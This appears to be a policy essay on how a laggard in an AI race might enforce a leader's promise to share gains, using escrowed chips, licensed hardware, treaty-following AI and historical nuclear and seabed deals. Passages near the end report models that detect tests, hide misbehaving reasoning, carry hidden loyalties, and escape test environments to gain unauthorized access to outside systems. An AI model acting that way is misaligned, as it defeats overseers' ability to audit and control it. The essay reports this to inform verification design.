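Forethought describes how two AI powers might do something similar by growing in step and responding to small violations before they become large ones. This would work only if each could see what the other was doing, each cared enough about the future to resist a quick gain, and, most importantly, no single violation could be decisive. Forethought worries that a state might assemble the key technologies in secret. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellites can help estimate the capacity of a rival's data centers but can't show what algorithms are running inside them.

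Forethought says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid improvement lasts and how much the leader can do without outside help. A leader that needs foreign factories to make its chips and robots stays vulnerable for longer than one that needs only better software.

Even a slow shift doesn't guarantee that the laggard will get what the winner promised. In the example, the rising state makes its offers because its rival can still fight, but that threat weakens every year. Once the rising state has a 90% chance of winning, its rival could expect only 8 from a war and might have to accept an offer of little more than that. A laggard that agreed to 30% of the prize might therefore receive it for a few years and then have to settle for less, unless it caught up.

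## Ways to make the winner's promise hold

A laggard's power to punish a broken promise shrinks as the winner pulls ahead. The laggard can collect its share of the gains while it still has that power, or rely on something other than its own strength to enforce the deal.

### Paying before the race is over

If the leader pays the laggard in advance, no one has to enforce the promise. But the leader can pay only from what it owns today, and most of the gains from winning don't exist yet.

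Advance payment can buy out weak competitors but not a close rival. In the earlier example of a thousandfold prize, a laggard with an even chance of winning would give up only if the deal made it about 32 times richer. If the two start out equally rich, the leader could only double the laggard's wealth, even by handing over everything it owns. That would be just enough for a laggard with a 10% chance of winning, while one with a 1% chance would settle for becoming 7% richer.

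The leader also has to trust the laggard, which could take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, note that lump sums fail for this reason unless an authority can enforce the contract. A large payment also doesn't show that the leader means well. In a formal model by Patell and Guest, a leader that plans to dominate its rival is just as willing to pay in advance as one with no such plan, because the payment costs the same whatever the leader does later.

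A winner with a decisive advantage could take back money or shares, but it would struggle to take back knowledge, such as how to make a medicine. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to make access to AI just as hard to take back. The leader would send a model to the laggard's own chips, where special hardware would prevent the laggard from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The laggard could use the model in private, and the leader couldn't withdraw it, though the model would slowly go out of date.

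The two sides can also trade in small steps. Suppose the leader pays the laggard 1 at the end of each month in which the laggard holds back, and each of those months is worth 3 to the leader. If the leader skipped a payment, it would save 1 but lose a net gain of 2 in every later month, because the laggard would start racing again. The laggard risks only one month's pay. The arrangement is self-enforcing until the leader is so far ahead that a month of the laggard's restraint is worth less than 1 to it.

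The laggard has to remain able to restart its AI program if the winner breaks its promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its most advanced work without dismantling its program. But an idle program loses researchers and its chips age, so a long halt gradually becomes permanent.

### Trading technology for restraint

One possible solution, in Stafford and Trager's model, is for the leader to compensate the laggard with technology, which keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. In the model, two states do research in rounds. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and one will be the breakthrough that ends the race, but neither state knows in advance which one. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states.

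In the deal, the laggard stops its own research into the dangerous technology. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing permanently. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself.

The leader benefits from being certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

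In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a round of research costs 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the race lasts 25 rounds on average if only the leader does research. A discovery earns 0.9 per round for a state that has it alone, or 0.45 for each state if both have it. Each state's research causes accidents that lower both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per round. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4 in every later round. Both states value the next round at 95% of the current one.

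The table shows results from the model's equations for different leads. It leaves out income from what each side knew at the start. The leader's columns show its choice just after a new discovery, when it is due to hand over an older one.

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard resumes racing | Leader shares | Leader refuses to share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
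| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | The laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | The deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | The leader stops sharing |

If the laggard is one discovery behind, it would win a race about 35% of the time, which is too good a chance to give up. If it is three behind, its chance is about 17%, and the leader would rather risk a race than keep giving technology away. Both sides prefer sharing to racing only when the lead is two discoveries, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

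High stakes help sustain this deal. If losing the race meant a loss of 1 per round instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal however large or small the lead, but the leader would have so little to fear from a race that it would never share.

The gap doesn't always have to be in a middle range. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far behind gives up without being offered anything. If accidents do enough damage, the leader will keep sharing however far ahead it is, to stop the laggard from experimenting. But if ordinary discoveries are extremely valuable, no gap will prevent a race.

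### Why technology can work where money fails

Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay in money. The laggard then learns nothing from the leader, so the gap grows with each discovery. Suppose the laggard would give up racing even without payment if it were ten discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying once the gap reached ten. The laggard would expect this and start racing again when the gap was nine, while it still had some chance of winning. The leader would then have no reason to pay when the gap was eight, since a race was about to start anyway. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the leader would not make even the first payment.

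The money deal unravels like this when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away. If discoveries are rare, the laggard can expect payments for so long that it may accept them. Money sometimes works when technology doesn't, so a laggard can't assume technology is always the safer payment.

The technology deal can still work with some secrecy. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still decide not to, because the research costs money and an accident would expose it. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two sides can agree that the leader will share one at fixed intervals. But if the leader's research went badly by chance, it might run out of discoveries to share, and the deal would collapse even though nobody had cheated.

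A more serious weakness is that the model gives both sides the same chance of making a discovery. In the example above, if the laggard's chance after it resumed racing were 35% per round instead of 40%, the leader would refuse to share at any lead. The same happens if the leader's chance rises to 50% and the laggard's stays at 40%. A leader whose AI speeds up its research could easily gain a bigger advantage than that. Higher stakes would allow for a larger difference between the two sides' chances, but the laggard would still have to be close behind in knowledge and able to do research nearly as fast as the leader.

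The deal also ends once the breakthrough happens. The loser then bears its loss in every later round, and nothing in the model makes the winner compensate it. Stafford and Trager show how to compensate a laggard during the race, which may be enough to prevent a reckless finish, but a laggard that wants a share of the gains after the race needs a different arrangement.

### Deposits and trustees

In an escrow arrangement, the leader deposits something valuable with a third party and loses the deposit if it breaks the agreement. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising ways for a state to make a promise credible, because it doesn't rely on voters or other countries to punish the state later. They also describe three difficulties with it.

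One question is when the custodian should return the deposit. If it does so on a fixed date, the winner can wait until then and break the promise the next day. Holding the deposit for several years after the leader builds powerful AI would at least give its rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

The deposit also has to be large enough. Suppose the winner becomes a thousand times richer and owes the loser 30% of its new fortune. Even if it had deposited everything it owned before the race, the deposit would be worth only one three-hundredth of the debt. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A government might pay a modest debt to get such artifacts back, but it is hard to imagine one giving up military dominance for them.

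The third difficulty is theft, since a winner strong enough to conquer its rival may also be strong enough to take back the deposit. The custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack, so the winner would have to attack the rival and the custodian at the same time.

Computing power may be the best thing to deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement. The chips could stay there indefinitely because the United States could still use them remotely. If a fixed fraction of all new chips went abroad, the deposit would grow with the winner's power.

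But the host would have to be willing to carry out this threat. It might hesitate to destroy valuable chips and provoke the most powerful country in the world over a late payment to someone else. Dividing the chips among several hosts would make it harder for the winner to intimidate or bribe them all, but the winner could still ignore the hosts once it had enough computing power at home.

Independent trustees could hold shares or money for the loser and sue if a winning company stopped paying. They depend on courts, so they are useful against a company only while its government can still control it. They can do very little against a winning state unless the assets they hold are abroad.

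An automatic penalty would not depend on anyone having the courage to impose it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly automatic penalty, since United Nations sanctions would return after a party complained of a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that would cut power to important military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. A missed payment should be easier to detect than a first strike, but the more damage the penalty did, the more the leader would worry about a false alarm. A winner could also build new data centers without the switch.

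### Pressure from chip suppliers

A group of countries outside the deal could threaten to stop supplying the winner. Advanced chips depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory, and for now the United States can't replace all of these.

An embargo would work slowly because it wouldn't switch off any chips the winner already had. If the winner had been doubling its stock every year, then after one year of embargo it would have half the chips it expected, and after two years a quarter. That would be a severe penalty during a race, but a winner that had gained a decisive advantage might not need more chips.

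These suppliers also rely on the United States for military protection. They might use their leverage to collect payments the United States owed them, but they seem unlikely to stop supplying it because it failed to pay China. China has some leverage of its own, since it refines most of the world's rare earth metals. After China tightened export controls on them in 2025, the United States suspended some of its own trade measures as part of a truce.

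Nobody knows how long this kind of leverage will last. The Netherlands' position looks secure for some years, because the machines that print the most advanced chips took decades to develop. But a leader can stockpile chips and build factories at home, and AI that is good at engineering could help it copy the equipment much faster. Suppliers would also lose leverage if most further progress came from better software. They should therefore bargain while the leader still needs regular deliveries.

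### Chips that need both sides' permission

Control over chips that are already running would be much stronger. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that work only with a current operating license, which would let each bloc of countries disable much of the other's AI computing power. They don't expect countries to do this regularly, but the threat would give laggards leverage to ask a leader to slow down or share its technology. A loser could also use the threat to demand a payment.

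Rivals with no custodian they all trust could rely on the chips instead, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). But they would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs don't match. Each bloc could also build the protective case around the other's chips, since it would want the case to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think countries could accept the extra cost if the security measures came to, say, 10% of the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

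Inspectors could take apart one finished device in every thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. That might deter a government from building a large secret data center out of altered devices. But it may take only one altered device to steal a powerful model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

This hardware could hold the winner to its promise for a while even after it gained a decisive advantage, if nearly all of its power depended on licensed chips. The hardware would stop working as a constraint once the winner had enough unlicensed chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. Meanwhile, companies are installing enormous numbers of chips without it.

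Aarne and Petrie also explain why a laggard should press for such a system early. The leader would much rather promise not to threaten anyone's sovereignty, since it could then keep its lead. By the time somebody invented a weapon that the promise didn't cover, the laggard would be too far behind to demand better terms. Limits on the lead itself would make a laggard safer, but the leader would have to give up far more.

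### AI systems that carry out the agreement

If AI replaces the people who might have refused to help break a promise, one remedy is to build AI that would refuse too. O'Keefe et al. (2025) call for "law-following" AI agents, which would obey their owners except when ordered to break the law.

*Law-Following AI 3* considers two AI companies that agree to adopt common safety measures and split their profits. If the winner's AI were not required to follow the law, it could create a second AI that secretly earned money and mailed checks straight to the winner's shareholders. The profits would never pass through the company, so the loser would have trouble claiming its share. The AI might also corrupt the courts.

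The companies could instead agree to use only law-following AI and let a neutral inspector check it. They would instruct each system to treat the agreement as binding on itself. In a dispute, neither company could use AI lawyers unless the other had free and equal access to them. Where the agreement was ambiguous, the AI would follow the stricter reading.

Law-following AI is less useful when the winner is a state, because a state can change its own laws. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow the text of a particular treaty instead. Before acting, an agent would look for parts of the treaty that might apply and interpret them, consulting rulings by an agreed tribunal if the text was unclear. It would refuse to act if the risk of a violation was too high. According to the article, this could make promises to share AI's benefits nearly irrevocable.

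An AI that refuses to break a treaty may not be enough to enforce a sharing deal, because a government can withhold a payment without asking the AI to do anything. The AI would have to control the money already and keep sending it despite orders to stop. A government that accepted this would be giving the AI control of part of its budget, and a mistake in the treaty or in the AI could be very hard to correct.

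The same technology could also enforce threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI's ability to make binding commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship. A country that could prove its AI would always pay a debt could also prove that its AI would attack unless others gave in.

An AI agent may favor whoever it works for, so two countries' agents could read the same clause in opposite ways while each country believes it is complying. This is probably a bigger obstacle than agents' ability to interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that AI-written briefs received average to superior scores in a 2025 international law competition for students, though judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organization, and AI has improved a lot since then.

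### What inspectors would have to check

Before relying on the winner's AI, a rival would need to know how the developers trained it and whether they gave it a hidden loyalty. The rival would also need to know that the winner was running the same weights the rival's inspectors had examined. Patell and Guest point out that someone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests, so an inspection is weak evidence of how the model will behave even a day later.

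The rival would also have to rule out secret AI systems elsewhere in the country. And if AI designs its own successors, each generation would have to pass the commitment on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous as well as difficult, since developers might need to change an AI's goals to fix a serious mistake. Even an AI that refused to attack anyone could still help to invent a weapon that people could use without it.

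*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. Some parts look achievable. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that two copies of a model's weights are identical, and inspectors could repeat parts of a training run to see whether it matches the developer's records. They would need a data center that both sides trusted, perhaps in a neutral country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that building one might take years of collaboration, because any hardware supplier could have hidden a weakness in it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets.

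Checking an AI's loyalties is much harder. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes evidence that models can detect tests and behave differently in use, which makes a one-time audit unreliable. A model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research showing that this reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and that models penalized for openly considering misbehavior learned to hide those thoughts.

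Models can mislead inspectors in these ways even when no developer intended it. A government that built a secret loyalty into its AI would presumably try to make it hard to find, and foreign inspectors would probably have less access to the AI than its developers.

On this evidence, a rival has good reason to want treaty-following AI as an extra safeguard, but it would be reckless to rely on that safeguard enough to give up its own AI program. Counting and tracking chips is a more realistic basis for an agreement in the next few years.

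### Where each device fails

A laggard could combine several of these devices, for example by taking technology during the race and keeping some of the leader's chips abroad for the period after it. This would be safest if the devices failed at different times.

| Device | Who enforces it | Does it survive a decisive advantage? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Nobody needs to make the leader pay, but someone must check the laggard's restraint | Knowledge does, while the winner can seize money and shares | The leader can't afford enough to satisfy a close rival |
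| Exchange in small steps | Each side, by stopping | No | The leader no longer needs the laggard's restraint |
| Technology in return for restraint | The laggard, by resuming the race | No | The gap is too large or too small, or the leader's research becomes much faster |
| Money or valuables in escrow | The custodian | Only if the winner can't seize them and still values them | The prize becomes far larger than the deposit |
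| Chips kept abroad | The host countries | For a while | The winner has enough chips at home, or the hosts are afraid to act |
| Independent trustees | Courts | Only if a state still controls the winning company | The winner is a state or can ignore one |
| Supply-chain pressure | Chipmaking countries | Briefly | The winner has stockpiled chips or can make its own |
| Chips that need a license from both sides | The rival, by withholding licenses | Possibly, if nearly all the winner's chips need one | The winner builds unlicensed chips or defeats the hardware |
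| Treaty-following AI | The winner's own AI | In principle | The winner retrains or replaces the AI, or inspectors miss a hidden loyalty |

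## What earlier promises to share delivered

Strong states offered weaker ones technology, money and security in return for restraint long before AI. In three nuclear deals, the weaker side gave up weapons or the right to build them. In two other agreements, on seabed mining and influenza, poorer countries supplied something richer ones wanted in return for a share of the resulting benefits.

### Civilian technology now, disarmament later

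The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It let the five members that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV promised "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. Article VI committed all members to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament but set no deadline.

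The United States and the Soviet Union at first planned only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Stafford and Trager, they added the promises to share technology and disarm because other countries objected, including several that could soon have built a bomb. American memoranda in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* record these countries' fear of permanent "second class status".

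Stafford and Trager see the treaty as a real example of trading technology for restraint. They also cite Swango, who denies this. He argues that in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and was willing to share technology with some countries that stayed outside the treaty. The link between technology and restraint grew stronger after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, when most suppliers began to require promises not to build weapons. But in 2008 the main supplier countries made an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty.

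The technical help has been modest but fairly reliable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which also inspects nuclear sites, had €1.1 billion for this work from 2015 to 2024, according to its *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). That is an average of about €740,000 a year for each of roughly 150 countries, for uses such as cancer treatment and pest control. Governments paid between 92% and 99% of the main fund's target each year. The help is only partly a reward for forgoing nuclear weapons, since India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the agency without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

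The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, noted that payments for 2025 had reached 99.6% of the target but complained that the resources were not "sufficient, assured and predictable".

Disarmament has a worse record. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the 1986 total at about 70,300. Most of the reduction since then came in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026, about a third of the 1970 figure. But the number of warheads available for military use is rising again, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

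Lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether this breaks the treaty. Some American officials have argued that Article VI requires only an honest attempt to negotiate. Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped draft the treaty, cited a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice found a duty to complete the negotiations as well as hold them.

The countries without nuclear weapons gave up some of their leverage in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent in return for further promises, including a ban on nuclear tests. The United States signed the test ban the next year but has never ratified it. A member can still leave the treaty on three months' notice, but for most, leaving would hurt them more than it would hurt the nuclear powers.

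When members met in 2026 to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft statement, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). One deleted passage had stated that extending the treaty forever did not entitle them to keep their weapons forever (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The conference still ended without agreement, mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

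The treaty did give the countries that gave up the bomb some assurance that their neighbors would not build one. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. American military protection probably explains part of this. The historian Jonathan Hunt concludes in *The Nuclear Club* that the system has mostly kept countries from turning civilian nuclear technology into weapons, but by "perpetuating hierarchy among nations".

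### Fuel oil and two reactors for North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze a working reactor, a partly built plant for extracting plutonium, and two larger reactors under construction. It promised to dismantle them all eventually. In return, the United States promised two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first of these reactors was running, according to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal.

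The two sides arranged the deal in steps. North Korea did not have to give inspectors a full account of its past nuclear work until much of the first new reactor was finished. It would then receive the reactor's most important parts and finish dismantling its old facilities when the second reactor was complete. The target date for the reactors was 2003.

Most of the oil arrived, but often late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. KEDO had delivered roughly 3.5 million tonnes when it stopped shipments in late 2002. The reactors were years behind schedule, and builders poured the first concrete for one of them only in August 2002. KEDO suspended construction in 2003 and canceled the project in May 2006, after spending about $1.5 billion and completing about a third of the work.

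The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil the next month. North Korea expelled the inspectors by the end of the year and soon restarted its reactor. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60.

KEDO blames the cancellation on North Korea's long failure to do what the reactor agreement required. But the United States had also been slow to keep its promises, leaving most sanctions in place until 2000 after agreeing to start reducing trade barriers within three months. Some American officials apparently expected the North Korean government to collapse before the reactors were due. The physicist Siegfried Hecker, who visited North Korea's main nuclear site several times, thinks the United States should have confronted North Korea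 over enrichment without abandoning the freeze.

Although this deal failed, it greatly limited North Korea's plutonium production. The country produced none at its main site for eight years, and it never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough for dozens of bombs a year.

### Reactor fuel and a promise about borders for Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads. It agreed to send them to Russia for dismantling in return for two very different kinds of compensation.

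The first was fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants. Under an agreement signed in January 1994, Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia would send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium over the same period. The United States advanced Russia $60 million toward the cost and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. The exchange worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

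The second payment was a promise about Ukraine's security. In the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), now called the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it or coerce it economically. If anyone questioned whether a country was keeping these promises, the three powers and Ukraine would "consult". The three powers also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but only if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons.

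The English version calls these promises "assurances", a word American negotiators chose because they did not want to promise to fight for Ukraine. The Russian and Ukrainian versions use the word for "guarantees", and all three versions are equally valid. Ukraine did not register the memorandum with the United Nations until October 2014, seven months after Russia annexed Crimea.

Ukraine asked for the promised consultations in 2014, but Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov refused to take part. He later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which contradicts the memorandum's first two clauses. Russia invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons, though the memorandum did not require it. In Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025), Ukrainian foreign minister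 Andrii Sybiha says his country now trusts "the strength of our army and weapons".

It is unclear how much Ukraine could have gained by holding out. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to build a usable force of its own. It would also have lost Western aid while its economy was collapsing. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep the weapons anyway, because no American promise would hold Russia back.

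### Mining the deep seabed

In the 1960s and 1970s, many people expected companies to make fortunes from lumps of metal lying on the ocean floor. Only rich countries had the technology to collect them. Developing countries proposed that the seabed beyond national waters belong to all of humanity, and the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention adopted this idea.

The convention created an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted to mine had to identify two sites of equal value and leave one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. It also had to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere. Governments would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans. The Authority would share its income from mining, giving particular consideration to poor countries.

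These terms were part of a larger bargain. The naval powers wanted their ships to pass freely through straits that other countries were enclosing within their territorial waters. Developing countries agreed to free passage, and coastal states gained control of fishing and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore.

The United States voted against the convention in 1982. The next year President Reagan announced that the country would follow the rules on navigation and coastal waters, which he considered existing international law. The United States could then have the parts of the bargain it wanted without sharing the seabed. Most other industrial countries also stayed out, so the Authority would have had little money and nobody to mine for it.

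In 1994, months before the convention took effect, governments rewrote the mining rules. They removed the compulsory sale of technology, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the limits on how much companies could mine. They also gave the main industrial countries enough votes to block important decisions. Most rich countries then joined, but the United States still has not ratified the convention.

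Developing countries kept the reserved sites and the principle of sharing, but there has been almost nothing to share. By 2025 the Authority had signed about 30 exploration contracts but not approved any commercial mining. Nauru and Tonga sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, to explore reserved sites. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. Within days the company applied for a permit that could let it mine without the Authority's approval.

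### Vaccines in return for viruses

Vaccine makers need samples of new influenza viruses, and many of these come from poorer countries. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Two years later, when a different influenza virus caused a pandemic, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine. The WHO eventually delivered about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

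The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011 was meant to set the terms of sharing in advance. Countries send virus samples to a network of laboratories run by the WHO. A company that wants the samples must first sign a contract. In it, a vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. Disputes that the parties can't settle go to binding arbitration. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs each year.

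The companies have paid most of this bill, which is about $28 million a year. The WHO has used the money to improve laboratories and prepare countries to receive vaccines. It has estimated that the contracts would provide around 400 million doses in a pandemic, but nobody knows whether those doses would arrive, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009.

Covid-19 is a reason to doubt such promises. In the spring of 2021, India stopped most vaccine exports while its own people were dying in large numbers, leaving one company little choice but to break its delivery schedule. COVAX, the international program for sharing Covid vaccines, delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for that year. Even if a contract signed before a pandemic binds a company, it cannot stop the company's government from blocking exports. The influenza framework also has a newer weakness,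 because a company that can design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may not need a virus sample, and so may never have to sign a contract.

### Small payments arrived and large ones did not

| Deal | What arrived | What did not | How the weaker side could retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Technical help and trade in civilian technology | Disarmament | By leaving the treaty, at a high cost to itself |
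| Agreed Framework | Most of the fuel oil | Both reactors | By restarting its nuclear program |
| Deal with Ukraine | Reactor fuel and help with dismantling | Respect for its borders | It couldn't, once the warheads were gone |
| Law of the Sea | Control of nearby waters and some reserved mining sites | Technology, loans and mining income | It had almost no means |
| Influenza framework | Yearly payments | Vaccines are not due until a pandemic | By withholding new samples |

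In every case, promises of early payments in installments were kept more reliably than promises of distant payments. In the deals with Ukraine and North Korea, the same governments kept their promises of early payments but not those of distant ones, so differences in honesty between governments can't explain the pattern.

The size of the payments might explain it instead. Fuel oil for North Korea cost well under $100 million in most years, while the two reactors had a budget of about $4.6 billion. The yearly bills for influenza and nuclear assistance are also tiny for the countries and companies that pay them. So these cases can't show that a government would pay a large debt just because it fell due in installments.

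A better explanation is that the side that made the promise still wanted something from the other. Each shipment of oil helped keep the North Korean freeze going, and each shipment of reactor fuel brought more warheads out of Ukraine. Vaccine makers pay partly because they will need next year's viruses. By 2014 Ukraine had nothing left to hand over under its deal, so Russia lost no warheads by breaking its promise.

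### What retaliation could achieve

North Korea kept more power to retaliate than any other party in these cases. Its spent reactor fuel stayed in the country, so when the oil stopped, North Korea could extract the plutonium within months. This threat probably helped keep the oil coming for eight years. But it did not get the reactors built, and it made it easier for Americans to believe that North Korea was cheating. An AI laggard that kept its chips and researchers ready would have similar leverage and arouse similar suspicion.

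Indonesia did better with a milder threat. It withheld influenza samples, which helped force negotiations that led to the influenza framework four years later. The threat worked partly because influenza keeps changing, so the rest of the world would always need new samples. But a weaker side that makes a single large concession, such as handing over an arsenal or closing an AI program for good, has nothing to withhold later.

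Timing also mattered. Countries that could have built nuclear weapons got promises written into the Non-Proliferation Treaty before they signed it. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, so these countries could no longer use its expiry date to bargain. By 2026 the nuclear powers were deleting even restatements of earlier commitments.

### When rich countries changed the terms

Rich countries rewrote the seabed deal before the seabed became valuable. By 1994 metal prices were low and mining looked decades away, which made it easier for developing countries to give up their share. Developing countries also hoped that doing so would get the rich countries to join. The American attempt to bypass the International Seabed Authority in 2025 better fits the more cynical theory that rich countries abandon sharing deals once the resource becomes valuable, since it came when governments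 were worried about supplies of nickel and cobalt.

Russia was poor and militarily weak when it signed the memorandum with Ukraine, and it had recovered much of its strength by 2014. This resembles the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. The shift in power only partly explains why Russia broke the agreement, because other things had also changed, including Ukraine's government and its relations with the European Union.

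### Why these cases are an imperfect guide to AI

None of these governments had a decisive advantage. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine even though other countries could punish it with sanctions and by arming Ukraine, which suggests that a winner no one could punish would be even less reliable. On the other hand, AI might make the winner so rich that it could easily pay for a few reactors. The promises that failed most badly, to disarm and to respect a border, were about power, so extra wealth would not necessarily have led governments to keep them.

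It is also hard to say what would have happened without each deal. North Korea might have built nuclear weapons sooner, or the United States might have bombed North Korea's reactor in 1994, as American officials considered doing. Nuclear arsenals might have shrunk after the Cold War even without a treaty promise to disarm.

Failures are also easier to remember than successes. Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their Soviet nuclear weapons for almost the same assurances Ukraine received, and Russia has invaded neither. The United States kept its promise to negotiate a permanent agreement for Intelsat. In 1993 it also agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Russian nuclear weapons, diluted into fuel for power plants. Russia delivered the fuel over twenty years and received about $17 billion for it. The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013, less than three months before Russian troops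 seized Crimea.

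## OpenAI's promise to stop and assist, and its profit cap

OpenAI was a small research lab when it made two promises about what it would do if AI became immensely powerful. In 2018 it said it would help a careful rival that got close to AGI first, and in 2019 it limited what its investors could earn. OpenAI gave up little by making these promises at the time. It is now one of the leading AI companies and is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its record is the best evidence available on whether a company will keep promises it made before the race was close.

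### The wording of the clause

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and published its charter in April 2018. The charter expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

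The promise fits OpenAI's unusual definition of success. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and under its charter it can fulfill that mission by helping someone else do so. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, an organization that really held this view would have very little enmity toward a careful rival.

But the wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. "Value-aligned" presumably describes a project that wants AGI to benefit everyone, which every leading lab says it wants. In 2018 the rival most likely to build AGI first was Google, and OpenAI's founders had started their lab partly to prevent that. Even so, a gentic.news summary of a New Yorker article gives Google as its example of a rival that OpenAI had promised to help. Today the obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded.

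"Safety-conscious" is just as hard to define. A lab might qualify because it does a lot of safety research, or fail to qualify because its models have caused trouble. By the second test, perhaps no lab qualifies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls this arguably the most serious incident of its kind, but notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

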